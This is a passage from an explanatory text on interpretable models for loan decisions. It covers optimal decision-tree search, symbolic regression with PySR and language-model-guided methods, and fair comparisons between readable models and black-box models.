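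Lin and colleagues' program, GOSDT, does this by combining two techniques. The first is dynamic programming, which breaks the problem into smaller ones and stores their solutions. Once a question has divided the cases, the best tree for one group doesn't depend on what happens in the other. If question j divides a set of cases s into s₁ and s₂, the lowest possible cost R* for s is:

R*(s) = the smaller of (cost of making s a leaf) and (the minimum over j of R*(s₁) + R*(s₂))

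GOSDT often reaches the same set of cases in several ways, for example by splitting on late payments and then income, or the reverse. It labels each subproblem by the cases in it, so it solves the subproblem only once. An earlier program, DL8.5, labels subproblems by the answers that lead to them and may repeat work when different answers select the same cases.

The other technique, branch and bound, discards questions that can't lead to the best tree. For every subproblem, the program keeps an upper and a lower limit on the cost. The cost of making the group a leaf is an upper limit. The lower limit can be the smaller of that cost and 2λ, because splitting the group produces at least two leaves, with a total cost of at least 2λ.

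In the example, suppose the program tries A first. B then separates the outcomes perfectly on both sides, so each side has a score of 0.02 and the whole tree has a score of 0.04. Next the program tries C. Each of C's two groups has 16 cases with the less common outcome, so a group's score is 0.01 + 16/80 = 0.21 if it is left as a leaf and at least 0.02 if it is divided. Any tree that starts with C therefore has a score of at least 0.04, which is no better than the tree already found, so the program can discard all such trees without checking any questions below C.

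When the upper and lower limits for the full dataset meet, GOSDT has proved that its tree is optimal. If the user stops it early, it reports how far from optimal the tree could still be. Greedy programs offer no comparable guarantee, as Quinlan conceded about ID3. An applicant who asks why the debt-ratio limit is 0.40 and not 0.45 can be told that the program considered 0.45 and that no tree using it had a lower cost on the training data. A tree using 0.45 may have the same cost, though, and the proof doesn't cover new applicants.

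Dynamic programming requires a measure that the program can optimize separately in each branch. Van der Linden, de Weerdt and Demirović explain this requirement in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Optimal Decision Trees using Dynamic Programming*, which describes their program STreeD. The number of errors meets it because errors in one branch don't affect those in another, but AUC doesn't because it compares cases from different leaves. Lin and colleagues use a slower variant of GOSDT for measures like AUC. The standard version can optimize accuracy and balanced accuracy.

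He and Little argue that many programs for yes-or-no features store and reuse solutions incorrectly, which would mean that some "optimal" trees might not be optimal. However, Lin and colleagues ran GOSDT, DL8.5 and BinOCT on the same small dataset, and all three found the same best accuracy, even though BinOCT uses a general-purpose optimization solver and doesn't rely on stored solutions in this way. The agreement suggests that any such error is not widespread, though one dataset can't settle the matter.

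### Searching fully near the root and greedily below

GOSDT can still take many minutes or hours on larger problems. Babbar and colleagues looked for a compromise by examining large collections of near-optimal trees. They found that the closer a question in these trees was to the leaves, the more likely it was to be the greedy choice. This makes sense, since a bad question at the root affects every case, while one near a leaf affects only a few.

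The program SPLIT searches all combinations of questions down to a chosen depth and completes each tree with greedy choices below it. It then keeps the best top part and replaces the greedy lower parts with optimal ones. For a tree of depth five, the search is fastest when the fully searched part is two questions deep. A faster variant, LicketySPLIT, tries every possible first question with greedy choices below, keeps the best, and repeats this in each branch. Its running time grows only with the square of the number of features.

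Either variant would solve the A, B, C example. Once A is the first question, B has a gain of one bit in both branches, so even a greedy program picks it next. If the outcome depended on three features in the same way, looking one question ahead would not be enough.

On a dataset of 17,379 hourly records of bicycle rentals, GOSDT took about 1,000 seconds, SPLIT about 10 and LicketySPLIT about one. Babbar and colleagues report speedups of more than 100 times in many cases, with a negligible loss of accuracy. Even LicketySPLIT could come within 0.001 of the optimal objective value. When λ is so high that the best tree has only a few leaves, SPLIT can be slower than GOSDT, but all three programs then finish in about a second. Unlike GOSDT, SPLIT and LicketySPLIT don't prove that their trees are optimal, so a lender using either could say that its tree is probably close to the best, but not that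 no better one exists.

### How much accuracy the search gains

The largest comparison so far, by van der Linden and colleagues, used 109 datasets with two outcomes. Optimal trees were more accurate on new cases than CART trees with the same depth limit, by 1.3 percentage points at depth three, 1.6 at depth four and 1.7 at depth five. According to Babbar and colleagues, Demirović and colleagues also found an average gap of 1 to 2 points, with gaps as large as 10 points on some datasets. For a lender with 10,000 applications a year, 1.5 points would mean 150 more correct predictions.

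*Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound* (Brita, van der Linden and Demirović, 2025) reports a larger average gap of 4.7 points at depth three on 16 datasets. Much of this gap comes from datasets with many possible outcomes. On a dataset of image segments of seven types, CART scored 56.8% and the optimal tree 87.1%. A tree of depth three has at most eight leaves, so one that predicts all seven types has at most one to spare. On the eight datasets with only two outcomes, as in most loan decisions, the gap averages 1.7 points, and on several it is close to zero.

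Other researchers have found that optimal trees have no advantage or do worse. Zharmagambetov and colleagues reported in 2021 that CART often beat optimal trees, and questioned whether "optimal" was the right word. Van der Linden and colleagues reviewed the experiments and found the comparison uneven, because CART could grow to depth 30 while a high λ kept the GOSDT trees to at most 3.4 leaves on average. In their own tests, CART without a depth limit had the highest average accuracy, marginally above optimal trees of depth five, but its trees were five times larger. Someone who cares only about accuracy therefore has little reason to run an optimal search, but a lender can use one to get about the same accuracy from a much smaller tree.

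Van der Linden and two of the other researchers also develop STreeD, the optimal-tree program they tested, so they have an interest in the result. But they tuned both methods and published their code. Their explanation also fits the pattern in earlier studies, where papers that propose optimal methods usually compare trees of equal depth, while papers that propose other methods usually don't limit CART's size.

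The difference can remain even with plenty of data. Van der Linden and colleagues tested optimal trees and CART on artificial data generated from trees with eight leaves. With more than 1,000 cases, both methods were 100% accurate, but CART used 11 leaves. When they limited CART to a depth of four, one more than the true trees needed, its accuracy levelled off at 98% however much data it received. On a real dataset of electricity prices, with 10,000 training cases, an optimal tree with eight leaves was about as accurate as a CART tree with more than a hundred.

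The artificial data also made it possible to check whether the questions in each tree were the true ones. CART found about as many of the true questions as the optimal method but added more false ones, especially when there were many features. These false questions seem more important for a refused applicant than a point or two of accuracy, because any of them may appear in the refusal letter as a reason.

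### Numerical features and larger datasets

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) put the practical limit for optimal trees at thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no features, with about ten minutes of computing. Numerical features are a particular problem because most programs accept only yes-or-no features. A user has to convert income, for example, into questions such as "Is income at most 30,000?" before the search begins. Including every possible threshold can produce thousands of questions, and each one enlarges the search.

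Brita and colleagues' program, ConTree, works on the numbers directly. A small change in a threshold moves only a few cases from one side to the other, which lets ConTree rule out many thresholds without testing them. Suppose the best tree with a debt-ratio limit of 0.40 at the root makes 50 more errors than the best tree found so far. If only 12 applicants have ratios between 0.40 and 0.41, raising the limit to 0.41 can remove at most 12 errors. The program can therefore skip 0.41 and every other threshold fewer than 50 applicants away.

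At depth three, ConTree found the optimal tree and proved it optimal for all 16 datasets, in under two and a half minutes each. Quant-BnB, an earlier program for numerical features, took more than two hours on several and exceeded the four-hour limit on one. ConTree finished 12 of the 16 within four hours at depth four, but only 8 at depth five. It often found a good tree early and spent most of the time proving there was no better one. A user who accepts a tree within 1% of the optimum can sometimes save nearly all of that time.

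Trees can also predict a number instead of a class, such as the amount a lender will recover after a default. Heredia Galleguillos and colleagues built such trees in four hours for datasets with numerical features and up to two million rows, and guaranteed a limit on how far the trees were from optimal.

*Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* (Tu and Fan, 2026) speeds up the search by merging identical rows into one weighted row. This doesn't change the best tree, and it made STreeD up to 121 times faster on five datasets. A second version also restricts the search to a small set of features that it keeps revising. Its trees are optimal only for the features in that set at the time, so a lender using it could no longer claim to have ruled out all alternatives.

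*Literati* (Upadhya and Cohen, 2026) allows more complicated questions about a single feature, such as whether income is either below 15,000 or between 40,000 and 60,000. The program penalizes each additional cutoff as well as each question. On 24 datasets, its trees were more accurate than those of other leading tree programs on both the training data and new cases. They may also be shorter, but a lender using the income question above would have to explain why it treats someone earning 50,000 like someone earning 10,000 and unlike someone earning 30,000.

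### Choosing the depth, λ and the thresholds

With all of these programs, the user has to choose how large the tree should be, usually by cross-validation. The user divides the training data into, say, five parts. For each candidate size, the user builds a tree on four parts, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used once for scoring. The user then picks the size with the best average score. Van der Linden and colleagues compared five ways of controlling size, including limits on depth or the number of questions and a penalty for each leaf. All five gave similar accuracy and were better than not tuning. Tuning only the depth was by far the fastest but gave slightly larger trees.

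The penalty per leaf, λ, is easier to choose when translated into a number of cases. FICO's public dataset on home-equity credit has 10,459 applicants, so each extra leaf must prevent about 105 errors if λ = 0.01, and about ten if λ = 0.001. Van der Linden and colleagues warn against setting λ to one divided by the largest acceptable number of leaves, as Lin and colleagues did in their experiments. With a limit of eight leaves, λ would be 0.125. The error rate plus the leaf penalties would then be 1 for a perfect tree with eight leaves but at most 0.625 for a single leaf, so the program would reject the perfect tree.

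The depth limit and the number of yes-or-no features largely determine the computing time. In van der Linden and colleagues' tests on artificial data with 100,000 cases, STreeD took seconds to build trees of depth four with 100 features, but more than two hours with 300.

Binning reduces the number of features by allowing only some thresholds for each numerical feature, often ten that divide the cases into groups of about equal size. Another shortcut skips every threshold between two neighboring cases with the same outcome, but this can lower the best possible training accuracy, as it did from 93.5% to 92.2% on a dataset that Lin and colleagues constructed. A third method, threshold guessing, first trains a large ensemble of small trees and then keeps only the thresholds that were useful in the ensemble.

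Binning seems to reduce accuracy only modestly in practice. Brita and colleagues' trees, which could use any threshold, were on average 0.7 points more accurate on new cases than optimal trees limited to ten thresholds per feature, and 1.0 point more accurate than those built with threshold guessing. Babbar and colleagues found almost no difference when they reduced thousands of candidate thresholds to between 40 and 60, but they measured the loss of SPLIT's trees on 2,000 cases per dataset, not the accuracy of fully optimal trees. A lender may prefer to choose round thresholds by hand anyway, because a debt-ratio limit of 0.40 is easier to state and defend than one of 0.3872. The search can still find the best tree that uses those thresholds.

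### Overfitting and unstable trees

A tree overfits when it learns chance patterns in the training data. The usual sign is that, as the tree grows, accuracy keeps rising on the training data but stays flat or falls on new cases. In *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021), a commercial program for optimal trees produced larger trees that fitted the training data better but predicted new cases no better, both on the FICO data and on COMPAS, a dataset about repeat offending.

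Some researchers have argued since the 1990s that optimal trees are especially prone to overfitting, because a thorough search finds accidental patterns that a greedy one misses. Van der Linden and colleagues found some support for this on small samples, where optimal trees of untuned size were less accurate on new cases than CART trees with the same depth limit. After tuning, the optimal trees were consistently more accurate. They also held up better when the researchers deliberately made some of the recorded outcomes wrong. With many wrong outcomes, CART trees without a depth limit were less accurate and much larger than the optimal trees.

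Instability is harder to notice because it need not lower accuracy. Suppose a lender has records of 100 past borrowers, half of whom defaulted. A question about the debt ratio misclassifies 30 of them, and a question about income misclassifies 31, so a greedy program starts with the debt ratio. If the lender replaces two defaulters who had high debt ratios and good incomes with two who had low debt ratios and poor incomes, the debt question misclassifies 32 borrowers and the income question 29. The program now starts with income, and it has to choose every later question again using different groups of borrowers. Changing two of the 100 records could produce a tree that looks entirely different and is about as accurate.

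Even with an optimal search, a small change in the data can change which tree is best. Near-ties appear to be common. On the FICO data, with λ = 0.02 and a maximum depth of five, Babbar and colleagues found 528 trees whose objective value was within 0.01 of the lowest. These trees belong to the Rashomon set, which Freiesleben and colleagues proposed using to judge whether a refusal is doubtful. Some may differ only in the order of their questions and classify every applicant the same way, while others may classify some applicants differently.

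More data makes trees more stable, at least when they are greedy and of limited depth. In van der Linden and colleagues' experiments on large datasets, the greedy choices eventually stopped changing as the number of cases grew. A lender can test its own tree by rebuilding it many times on random samples of its records and noting which applicants get a different decision. If the rebuilt trees contain different questions but still lead to the same applicant being refused, the refusal doesn't depend on a few old records, although the reasons given in the refusal letter might.

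## Finding a formula with symbolic regression

A decision tree with a debt-ratio limit of 0.40 treats ratios of 0.41 and 0.90 alike unless another question separates them. A formula can let the risk rise gradually with the ratio, and it can add up the effects of several features. But a good formula is harder to find than a good tree, because the program has to choose the formula's shape as well as its constants.

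### Formulas as trees of symbols

Programs for symbolic regression usually store a formula as a tree of symbols. Unlike a decision tree, this kind of tree asks no questions and only records the order of a calculation. The invented lender's formula was:

r = 0.8 × late payments + 4 × (debt ratio)²

Its tree has a plus sign at the top and two branches. On the left, a multiplication sign joins 0.8 and the number of late payments. On the right, another joins 4 and a squaring operator, which has the debt ratio below it.

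A formula's size is usually the number of symbols in its tree. PySR, a widely used open-source program, counts each operator, constant and use of a feature as one symbol by default, according to PySR's *Features and Options*. The loan formula has a size of 8 because it contains four operators (a plus sign, two multiplication signs and the square), two constants and two features. Without a squaring operator, PySR would have to write the square as debt ratio × debt ratio, which would increase the size to 9.

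### How PySR evolves formulas

PySR uses genetic programming, and its developer designed it for scientists (Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, describes the method). The search starts from random formulas of size 3, such as 3.2 + debt ratio. With the default settings in PySR's *API Reference*, it then repeats three steps:

1. Draw 15 formulas at random and select the best one. In about 2% of cases, select a lower-ranked one instead.
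2. Copy the selected formula and change the copy at random.
3. Put the copy in the place of the oldest formula.

Removing the oldest formula instead of the worst keeps the collection from filling up early with variants of one promising candidate.

Most of the changes in the second step are mutations. A mutation can replace one operator with another, swap features, add a symbol or delete a branch. For example, inserting a squaring operator above the debt ratio in 0.8 × late payments + 4 × debt ratio gives the lender's formula. In about 3% of steps, PySR instead performs a crossover, in which two formulas exchange branches. For example, exchanging the constant 2 in 0.8 × late payments + 2 for the branch 4 × (debt ratio)² in 4 × (debt ratio)² − 1 also produces the lender's formula. The other formula becomes 2 − 1, which is useless and unlikely to be selected again.

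Random changes find constants slowly. The formula 0.1 × late payments + 30 × (debt ratio)² has the right shape, but its predictions would be so poor that the search would probably favor formulas with the wrong shape. PySR therefore regularly pauses the evolution to fit the constants with BFGS, a standard numerical method that adjusts them all together to reduce the error. Cranmer reports that this greatly improves the search when the true formula contains unknown constants, as it nearly always does with real data.

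PySR also simplifies formulas during these pauses, for instance by replacing 2 − 1 with 1. It doesn't simplify after every change, because a redundant formula can be a step toward a useful one. Cranmer's example is x × x − x × x, which equals zero. Changing one x to y gives x × x − x × y, which the search might not have reached otherwise.

Longer formulas can usually fit the training data better, so candidates tend to grow. PySR counters this by penalizing the sizes that have recently been most common. If most recent candidates have 20 symbols, the penalty pushes the search toward both shorter and longer ones. PySR also runs 31 separate populations by default and occasionally moves formulas between them, which helps when one population stops improving.

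### Choosing a formula from the Pareto front

PySR keeps the most accurate formula it has found at each size. Once it drops those that a shorter formula matches or beats, the remaining formulas form a Pareto front, on which accuracy improves only if size increases. The user then has to choose one. Suppose the lender's search ends with four formulas, with invented values for the loss, which is the average squared error on the training data:

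| Size | Loss | Fall in log loss | Added symbols | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.40 | – | – | – |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 2 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 1.39 | 3 | 0.46 |
| 15 | 0.045 | 0.11 | 7 | 0.02 |

The score is the fall in log loss per added symbol:

score = (ln(previous loss) − ln(loss)) / (size − previous size)

Because of the logarithm, halving the loss counts equally whether the loss falls from 0.40 to 0.20 or from 0.04 to 0.02.

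PySR's default rule rejects every formula with a loss more than 1.5 times the lowest, then picks the one with the highest score from the rest. The lowest loss here is 0.045, so the limit is 0.0675. Only the formulas of size 8 and 15 pass, and PySR picks size 8 because it has the higher score. The limit matters when a very short formula brings a large improvement. If the formula of size 5 had a loss of 0.10, it would have the highest score, 0.69, but PySR would still pick size 8 because 0.10 is over the limit. Users can also set PySR to pick the highest score or the lowest loss among all the formulas, or they can choose by hand, as Schmidt and Lipson did.

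The factor of 1.5 is arbitrary. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (2025) argues that accuracy and complexity have no common unit, so rules for trading one against the other lack a clear justification. It proposes choosing the formula with the shortest description length, roughly the number of bits needed to record both the formula and its remaining errors. A simpler check is to score all four formulas on validation data. If the formula of size 15 does no better there than the one of size 8, the lender has no reason to ask applicants to read seven more symbols.

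### Why the best formula is hard to find

The number of possible formulas grows very quickly with size. Suppose the lender allows only the four arithmetic operators, and each end point of the tree holds one of three features or a constant. A formula with k operators has k + 1 end points, so the number of formulas is:

Cₖ × 4ᵏ × 4ᵏ⁺¹

where Cₖ is the number of tree shapes with k operators (1, 2, 5, 14 and so on). This gives 64 formulas of size 3, 2,048 of size 5, about 3.7 million of size 9 and about 461 billion of size 15. Many are duplicates, such as a + b and b + a, but each constant can also take any value.

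Programs that find optimal decision trees have a similar number of candidates to search, but they can optimize each branch separately. This generally doesn't work for formulas, because the best left half of a formula depends on the right half.

Virgolin and Pissis (2022), in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard*, proved that finding the best formula is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as NP-complete problems such as finding the best decision tree. Their proof starts from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some given numbers, each used any number of times, can add up to a target. For example, 6, 9 and 20 can make 44 (6 + 9 + 9 + 20) but not 43. This example can be turned into symbolic regression on a dataset with a single row, where the three features are 6, 9 and 20, the outcome is 44, and formulas can use only addition. A formula with no error exists exactly when the numbers can add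 up to the target, so a fast way to find the best formula would also solve the original problem quickly.

The same row becomes trivial if formulas can multiply features by constants, since 44/6 times the first feature is 44. *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (2024) therefore gives a second proof, intended to cover more complex formulas such as sin(x² + 2x³). Both proofs concern the worst case, so a search on a particular dataset may still succeed quickly. But Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026) report in *ERBench* that all known methods recover fewer of the true formulas as the formulas become more complex.

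### Exhaustive and neural search

Some programs avoid the randomness of genetic programming by trying every formula up to a certain size. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression* puts the practical limit at about 10 symbols, which takes roughly 200 hours on one processor. The lender's formula has eight, so it is short enough for this kind of search. The search time grows so fast with length that even much more computing power would raise the limit by only about one symbol. To search for longer formulas, a program has to rule out many shapes in advance. *Symbolic Regression by Exhaustive Search* (2021) describes the choice as either searching all of a restricted set of formulas or searching part of a nearly complete set.

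Fong and Motani (2025), in *Pareto-Optimal Fronts for Benchmarking Symbolic Regression Algorithms*, used exhaustive search to find the best R² at each formula length for 34 standard datasets. Researchers had mostly compared programs with one another, which can't show whether all of them miss a better formula. With these results, they can measure how far a program falls short of the best possible R². The constants still need numerical fitting, and Fong and Motani compared eight methods for it. Unlike genetic programming, an exhaustive search could support a lender's claim that no other formula of the same length, built from the same operators, fits the training data better, much like the claim available for optimal trees.

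Other programs use neural networks to guide the search, and Virgolin and Pissis describe three kinds. AI Feynman trains a network on the data and uses it to look for symmetries, which let the program rule out many formulas. In deep symbolic regression, a network generates formulas and learns from how well they fit. Programs of the third kind train a network in advance on many artificial formulas so that it can produce a formula directly from a new dataset. In all three cases, the final model is a formula that an applicant can read without knowing anything about the network that helped find it.

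Cranmer tested six programs on data for nine scientific laws that researchers had discovered from measurements, such as Kepler's third law. Each program had five attempts per law, with up to an hour on eight processor cores. PySR found the law in 35 of the 45 attempts, succeeding every time on seven laws and never on the other two. Deep symbolic regression succeeded 22 times, and a network trained in advance on billions of formulas never succeeded. Cranmer developed both PySR and the test, and judged by eye whether a formula was correct. Deep symbolic regression might also have done better with someone more familiar with the software, because 17 of its 23 failures produced no usable formula.

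### Language models that propose formulas

In some newer methods, a language model proposes the formulas. LLM-SR, for example, gives the model a description of the problem and the names of the features, and the model writes formulas with blanks for the constants. A numerical method fills in the constants and scores the result, and the model uses the scores to write better formulas. Unlike random mutation, a language model can use the meaning of the features and what it has learned about the subject.

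That knowledge also makes the methods hard to test. The usual benchmark is a set of about 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, most of which were probably in a language model's training data. *LLM-ACES* (2026) checked for memorization and exactly recovered 31 of 120 Feynman equations and 17 of 63 systems from a second benchmark. It interprets these exact matches as a sign of recall. In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that errors on Feynman problems dropped sharply within the first few attempts, which would be expected if the model had memorized the answers.

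Shojaee and colleagues created 239 problems that should be harder to recall. They made 111 of them by solving known equations for a different variable. The other 128 combine familiar scientific terms with invented ones. The best method used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and found the correct form for 31.5% of the rearranged equations. The methods did much worse on the rearranged equations than on the original Feynman equations, even when the formulas were equally long.

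Newer methods make much more accurate predictions. *InsightSR* (2026) reports exact recovery of 95% of the Feynman equations. On the rearranged versions, it met a 10% error tolerance in 80% of cases, versus 50% for the best earlier method. A formula can predict accurately without being correct, though. In the tests of *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026), every method found the correct form in fewer than 10% of cases. *A-SR* (2026) warns that rearranged equations can still contain recognizable pieces. Kahlmeyer and colleagues keep their test formulas secret, which makes it less likely that a model has seen them.

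Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth*, asked how much the language model contributes. They used a simple program with a fixed list of 10 to 60 terms, such as powers, logarithms and products of features. The program starts with the features themselves and adds up to five terms, one at a time, refitting all the constants after each addition. It has no information about what the features mean. Yao and colleagues counted a problem as solved when more than 95% of the test predictions were within 1% of the true value:

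| Source of the terms | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Full fixed list | 78% |
| Language model alone | 50% |
| Full list and language model | 77% |
| List with only powers and products | 28% |
| Reduced list and language model | 58% |

The test used 129 problems with invented terms, of which the best published language-model method had solved 64%. The language model added almost nothing to the full list but filled many of the gaps in the reduced one. It also did better when given the real feature names, which suggests that its knowledge of the subject helped. These results suggest that a language model is most useful to a lender who is unsure which operators or terms to allow.

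Recall is arguably less of a problem in lending than in these tests, since no textbook contains the true formula for loan defaults. A language model might propose a formula because many lenders use something similar, but the formula would be as readable as any other, and the lender could test it on its own loan records.

### How the methods compare

Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) updated SRBench, the main benchmark for symbolic regression, in *Call for Action*. They tested 25 methods on 24 datasets. Half of the datasets are ordinary prediction problems, and the other half contain real or generated data for scientific relationships, most of them known laws. Each method ran 30 times on each dataset, with up to six hours to tune its settings and one hour to find a formula on a single processor core. They scored the methods by R² on the quarter of the data held back for testing.

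No method was best on every dataset, and some that did poorly overall had the best result on one dataset. The genetic programming methods Brush, GP-GOMEA and GPZGD were among the leaders on the ordinary prediction problems. Most of the leading methods fit constants numerically, which supports Cranmer's emphasis on this step. The ranking uses the best of the 30 runs on each dataset, so someone who runs a program once should expect a worse result. Several of the researchers also develop methods in the comparison, including PySR and Brush.

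On the scientific data, only one method recovered an original law. This is surprising because these datasets include all nine laws from Cranmer's earlier test, in which PySR found seven. Some of the gap may come from the more generous conditions of Cranmer's test, which gave PySR eight cores and counted an attempt as a success if the law appeared anywhere on the Pareto front.

Another likely reason is that Aldeia and colleagues standardized the data first, which usually means subtracting each column's average and dividing by its spread. Kepler's third law relates the square of a planet's period to the cube of its distance from the sun, but this simple relationship disappears once the averages are subtracted. A lender could lose a simple formula in the same way, so it may be better to search with features in their original units.

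### From a formula to a yes-or-no decision

Symbolic regression normally predicts a number, which a lender must turn into a decision. The simplest way is to set a threshold. The program fits a formula to past loan outcomes, coded as 1 for default and 0 for repayment, and the lender refuses applicants whose predicted number is above the threshold.

A logistic link also produces a probability. It puts the formula's result, z, through the same curve as in the invented neural network:

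p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The program then looks for the formula with the lowest cross-entropy. This is the average of −ln(p) for borrowers who defaulted and −ln(1 − p) for those who repaid, so a confident wrong prediction raises it much more than a less confident one. PySR includes several losses for classification and lets users write their own. Since p rises with z, any limit on p corresponds to a limit on z, so an applicant can check a decision by calculating z and comparing it with that limit, without using the exponential.

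Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *ECSEL*, built a classifier from one family of formulas, called signomials. A signomial is a sum of terms, each of which multiplies a constant by features raised to various powers:

z = α₁ × x₁^β₁₁ × x₂^β₁₂ × … + α₂ × x₁^β₂₁ × x₂^β₂₂ × … + …

The lender's formula is a signomial with two terms. In the first, late payments have a power of 1 and the debt ratio has a power of 0. In the second, these powers are 0 and 2. The user fixes the number of terms in advance, so ECSEL doesn't need to search through formula shapes. It gradually adjusts the constants and powers to reduce the cross-entropy plus a penalty on large powers. The penalty pushes many powers toward zero, which removes those features from the formula. On 9 of 11 classification datasets, ECSEL came within one percentage point of the best of six methods, including a neural network.

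The effect of a feature is easy to state when a formula has only one term. Lumadjeng and colleagues give a one-term formula for predicting whether a visitor to an online shop will buy something. The exit rate has a power of −0.41, so raising its value in the formula by 10% lowers z by about 4%. Longer formulas are harder to read. Their formula for detecting fraudulent payments has two terms with 13 powers between them, though most are close to zero. The largest power, 1.42, is on the account balance before the payment, so doubling the balance multiplies the second term by about 2.7.

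ECSEL's formulas are less readable than they look because they use rescaled features. Fractional and negative powers require positive inputs, so ECSEL first converts each feature to a positive range, such as 1 to 10. If debt ratios ran from 0 to 1, the applicant's ratio of 0.43 would enter the formula as 4.87, and the lender would have to explain the conversion.

Also, p may not be a realistic probability. The online shop's formula is a single positive term, so z is never negative and p is never below 0.5, even though only 15.5% of visits ended in a purchase. Lumadjeng and colleagues chose a decision threshold of 0.559 because, on validation data, it gave the best F1 score, which balances finding actual purchases against avoiding false alarms. They acknowledge that ECSEL's scores may need a separate correction before anyone can treat them as probabilities.

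### Choosing operators, a size limit and units

By default, PySR uses only the four arithmetic operators and allows up to 30 symbols. Users can add other operators, such as squares, logarithms or conditions that apply one expression below a threshold and another above it. A suitable operator can shorten the formula, but every added operator enlarges the search. A lender has little reason to allow sines, for example, because it would have to explain why risk repeatedly rises and falls as income grows. The 30-symbol limit also seems far too high for a refusal letter, since the eight-symbol formula already needs some explanation.

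Counting every symbol as one is a crude measure of how hard a formula is to read. Cranmer argues that the best definition of simplicity depends on the reader, since a function that is common in particle physics may look strange to someone who studies fluids. PySR therefore lets users choose how much each symbol counts. A lender could count a logarithm as three symbols, which would keep it out of the formula unless it improved accuracy considerably. Users can also forbid particular combinations, such as a logarithm inside another logarithm. The documentation recommends limiting exponents to a single constant or feature, which allows (x + 3)^5.5 but not 5.5^(x + 3).

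Units can rule out some meaningless formulas. If the user enters the unit of each feature, PySR adds a large penalty to formulas with inconsistent units, such as one that adds an income in euros to a debt in dollars. By default, constants can have units, so PySR would accept this sum if the formula multiplied the income by a constant. Requiring all constants to be pure numbers prevents this but also rules out some reasonable formulas, such as one that converts each thousand euros of income into a number of risk points.

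### Different formulas from different runs

*Symbolic Regression by Exhaustive Search* observes that, because genetic programming is random, it can end with several formulas of similar size and quality that have completely different structures and use different features. If the lender ran its search a second time, it might get this formula, with the same limit of 1.5:

r = 0.45 × late payments + 2.4 × debt ratio

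Applicants with no late payments are refused if their debt ratio is above 0.61 under the first formula or 0.63 under the second. With one late payment, the limits are 0.42 and 0.44. The formulas would give the same decision for most of these applicants. But the applicant from the invented example, who has one late payment and a ratio of 0.43, is refused under the first formula with a score of 1.54 and approved under the second with a score of 1.48.

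PySR can produce the same formula every time if the user fixes the starting point of its random numbers and turns off parallel computing. An auditor could then confirm that the lender obtained its formula from the data as described. But the choice of starting point would still be arbitrary, and a different one might have produced a formula that approved the loan. The lender could learn more by running the search from many starting points and checking whether formulas of similar accuracy give the applicant the same decision.

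### Predictions outside the range of the data

A formula can fit the available data very well and still be badly wrong beyond it. Kahlmeyer and colleagues fitted a polynomial to the first 35 minutes of a cooling object's temperatures. It was accurate for that period but later predicted that the object would be colder than the room. A formula from PySR did better because it came closer to the true law of cooling. But symbolic regression doesn't always find such a formula. In the tests by Shojaee and colleagues, every method made larger errors outside the range of the training data.

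Sometimes the data isn't enough to tell two formulas apart. Kahlmeyer and colleagues point out that x² and x² + log x are almost identical for large x, so even slight noise hides the difference. Near zero, however, log x falls without limit, so the two formulas give very different results.

Division can cause similar trouble in lending. Suppose a formula includes the term 12,000 / income, and nearly all past borrowers earned at least 20,000. The term adds at most 0.6 points for them, but it adds 12 points for a student who earns 1,000. A decision tree would put the student in the same leaf as other low-income applicants, so its score may also be wrong but can't be extreme. A lender that uses a formula could state the range of the training data and have a person decide cases outside it.

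### Short formulas that nobody can interpret

Some short formulas give a reader little insight. For Kepler's data, the formula closest to the true law in the comparison by Aldeia and colleagues was:

period = 1.98 × tanh(0.66 × distance − 0.56) + 0.78

The formula has only ten symbols, and its R² rounds to 1.00. It uses tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at both ends, so it implies that the period hardly increases for very distant planets, whereas under Kepler's law the period keeps increasing. Six planets were apparently too few to expose the mistake, and nothing in the formula indicates the real relationship between distance and period. A formula for supernova data is more complex, with 29 symbols and division by an expression containing sines.

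Anyone with a calculator could check either formula's arithmetic, so both are simulatable in Lipton's sense. But a refused applicant also needs to know what each part of the formula stands for and whether it makes sense. The number of symbols doesn't reliably show how easy this is, which is one reason some researchers have asked experts to rate formulas directly.

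## Measuring how much accuracy a readable model costs

A lender that chooses a small tree or a short formula may make some wrong decisions that a neural network would have avoided. How many depends on the data. On some credit datasets, a good readable model is nearly as accurate as the best network, while on some physical measurements its error is almost twice as large as the network's. The measured difference also depends on how carefully researchers make the comparison.

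### What a fair comparison requires

The accuracy lost by using a readable model is the score of the best model of any kind minus the score of the best readable model, with both tested on the same new cases. Researchers can overestimate or underestimate this difference.

Tuning one method more carefully than another is a common mistake. IGANN, for example, is a neural network restricted to adding up one curve per feature, so people can read it the same way as an explainable boosting machine (EBM). Its developers reported that it could outperform EBMs. Billa and colleagues found that EBMs often did better, and they attribute the difference to a single setting that kept the EBMs in the earlier study from using any two-feature terms.

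Comparing a readable model only with a weak unreadable one can also hide the loss of accuracy. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) rated 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets with the Elo system from chess, in which a lead of 400 points means an expected win rate of 91%. It assigned 1,000 points to a random forest, a large collection of trees that vote, with default settings. EBMs, which are readable, scored 1,236 after tuning. CatBoost, a program for gradient-boosted trees, scored 1,475 after tuning. Its models are sums of hundreds or thousands of small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. A researcher who compared EBMs only with the random forest would wrongly conclude that readability doesn't reduce accuracy.

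Both models should also face the same test cases. Suppose a lender tests a tree and a network on 2,500 past borrowers. The tree is right about 1,875 of them (75%) and the network about 1,905 (76.2%). If the models had faced different borrowers, each percentage would have a margin of error of about 1.7 points, and the gap of 1.2 points would mean little. With the same borrowers, the lender can look only at the cases where the models disagree. If there are 200 of these, and the network is right about 115 and the tree about 85, the 95% interval for the gap is:

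(115 − 85 ± 1.96 × √200) / 2,500 = 0.1 to 2.3 percentage points

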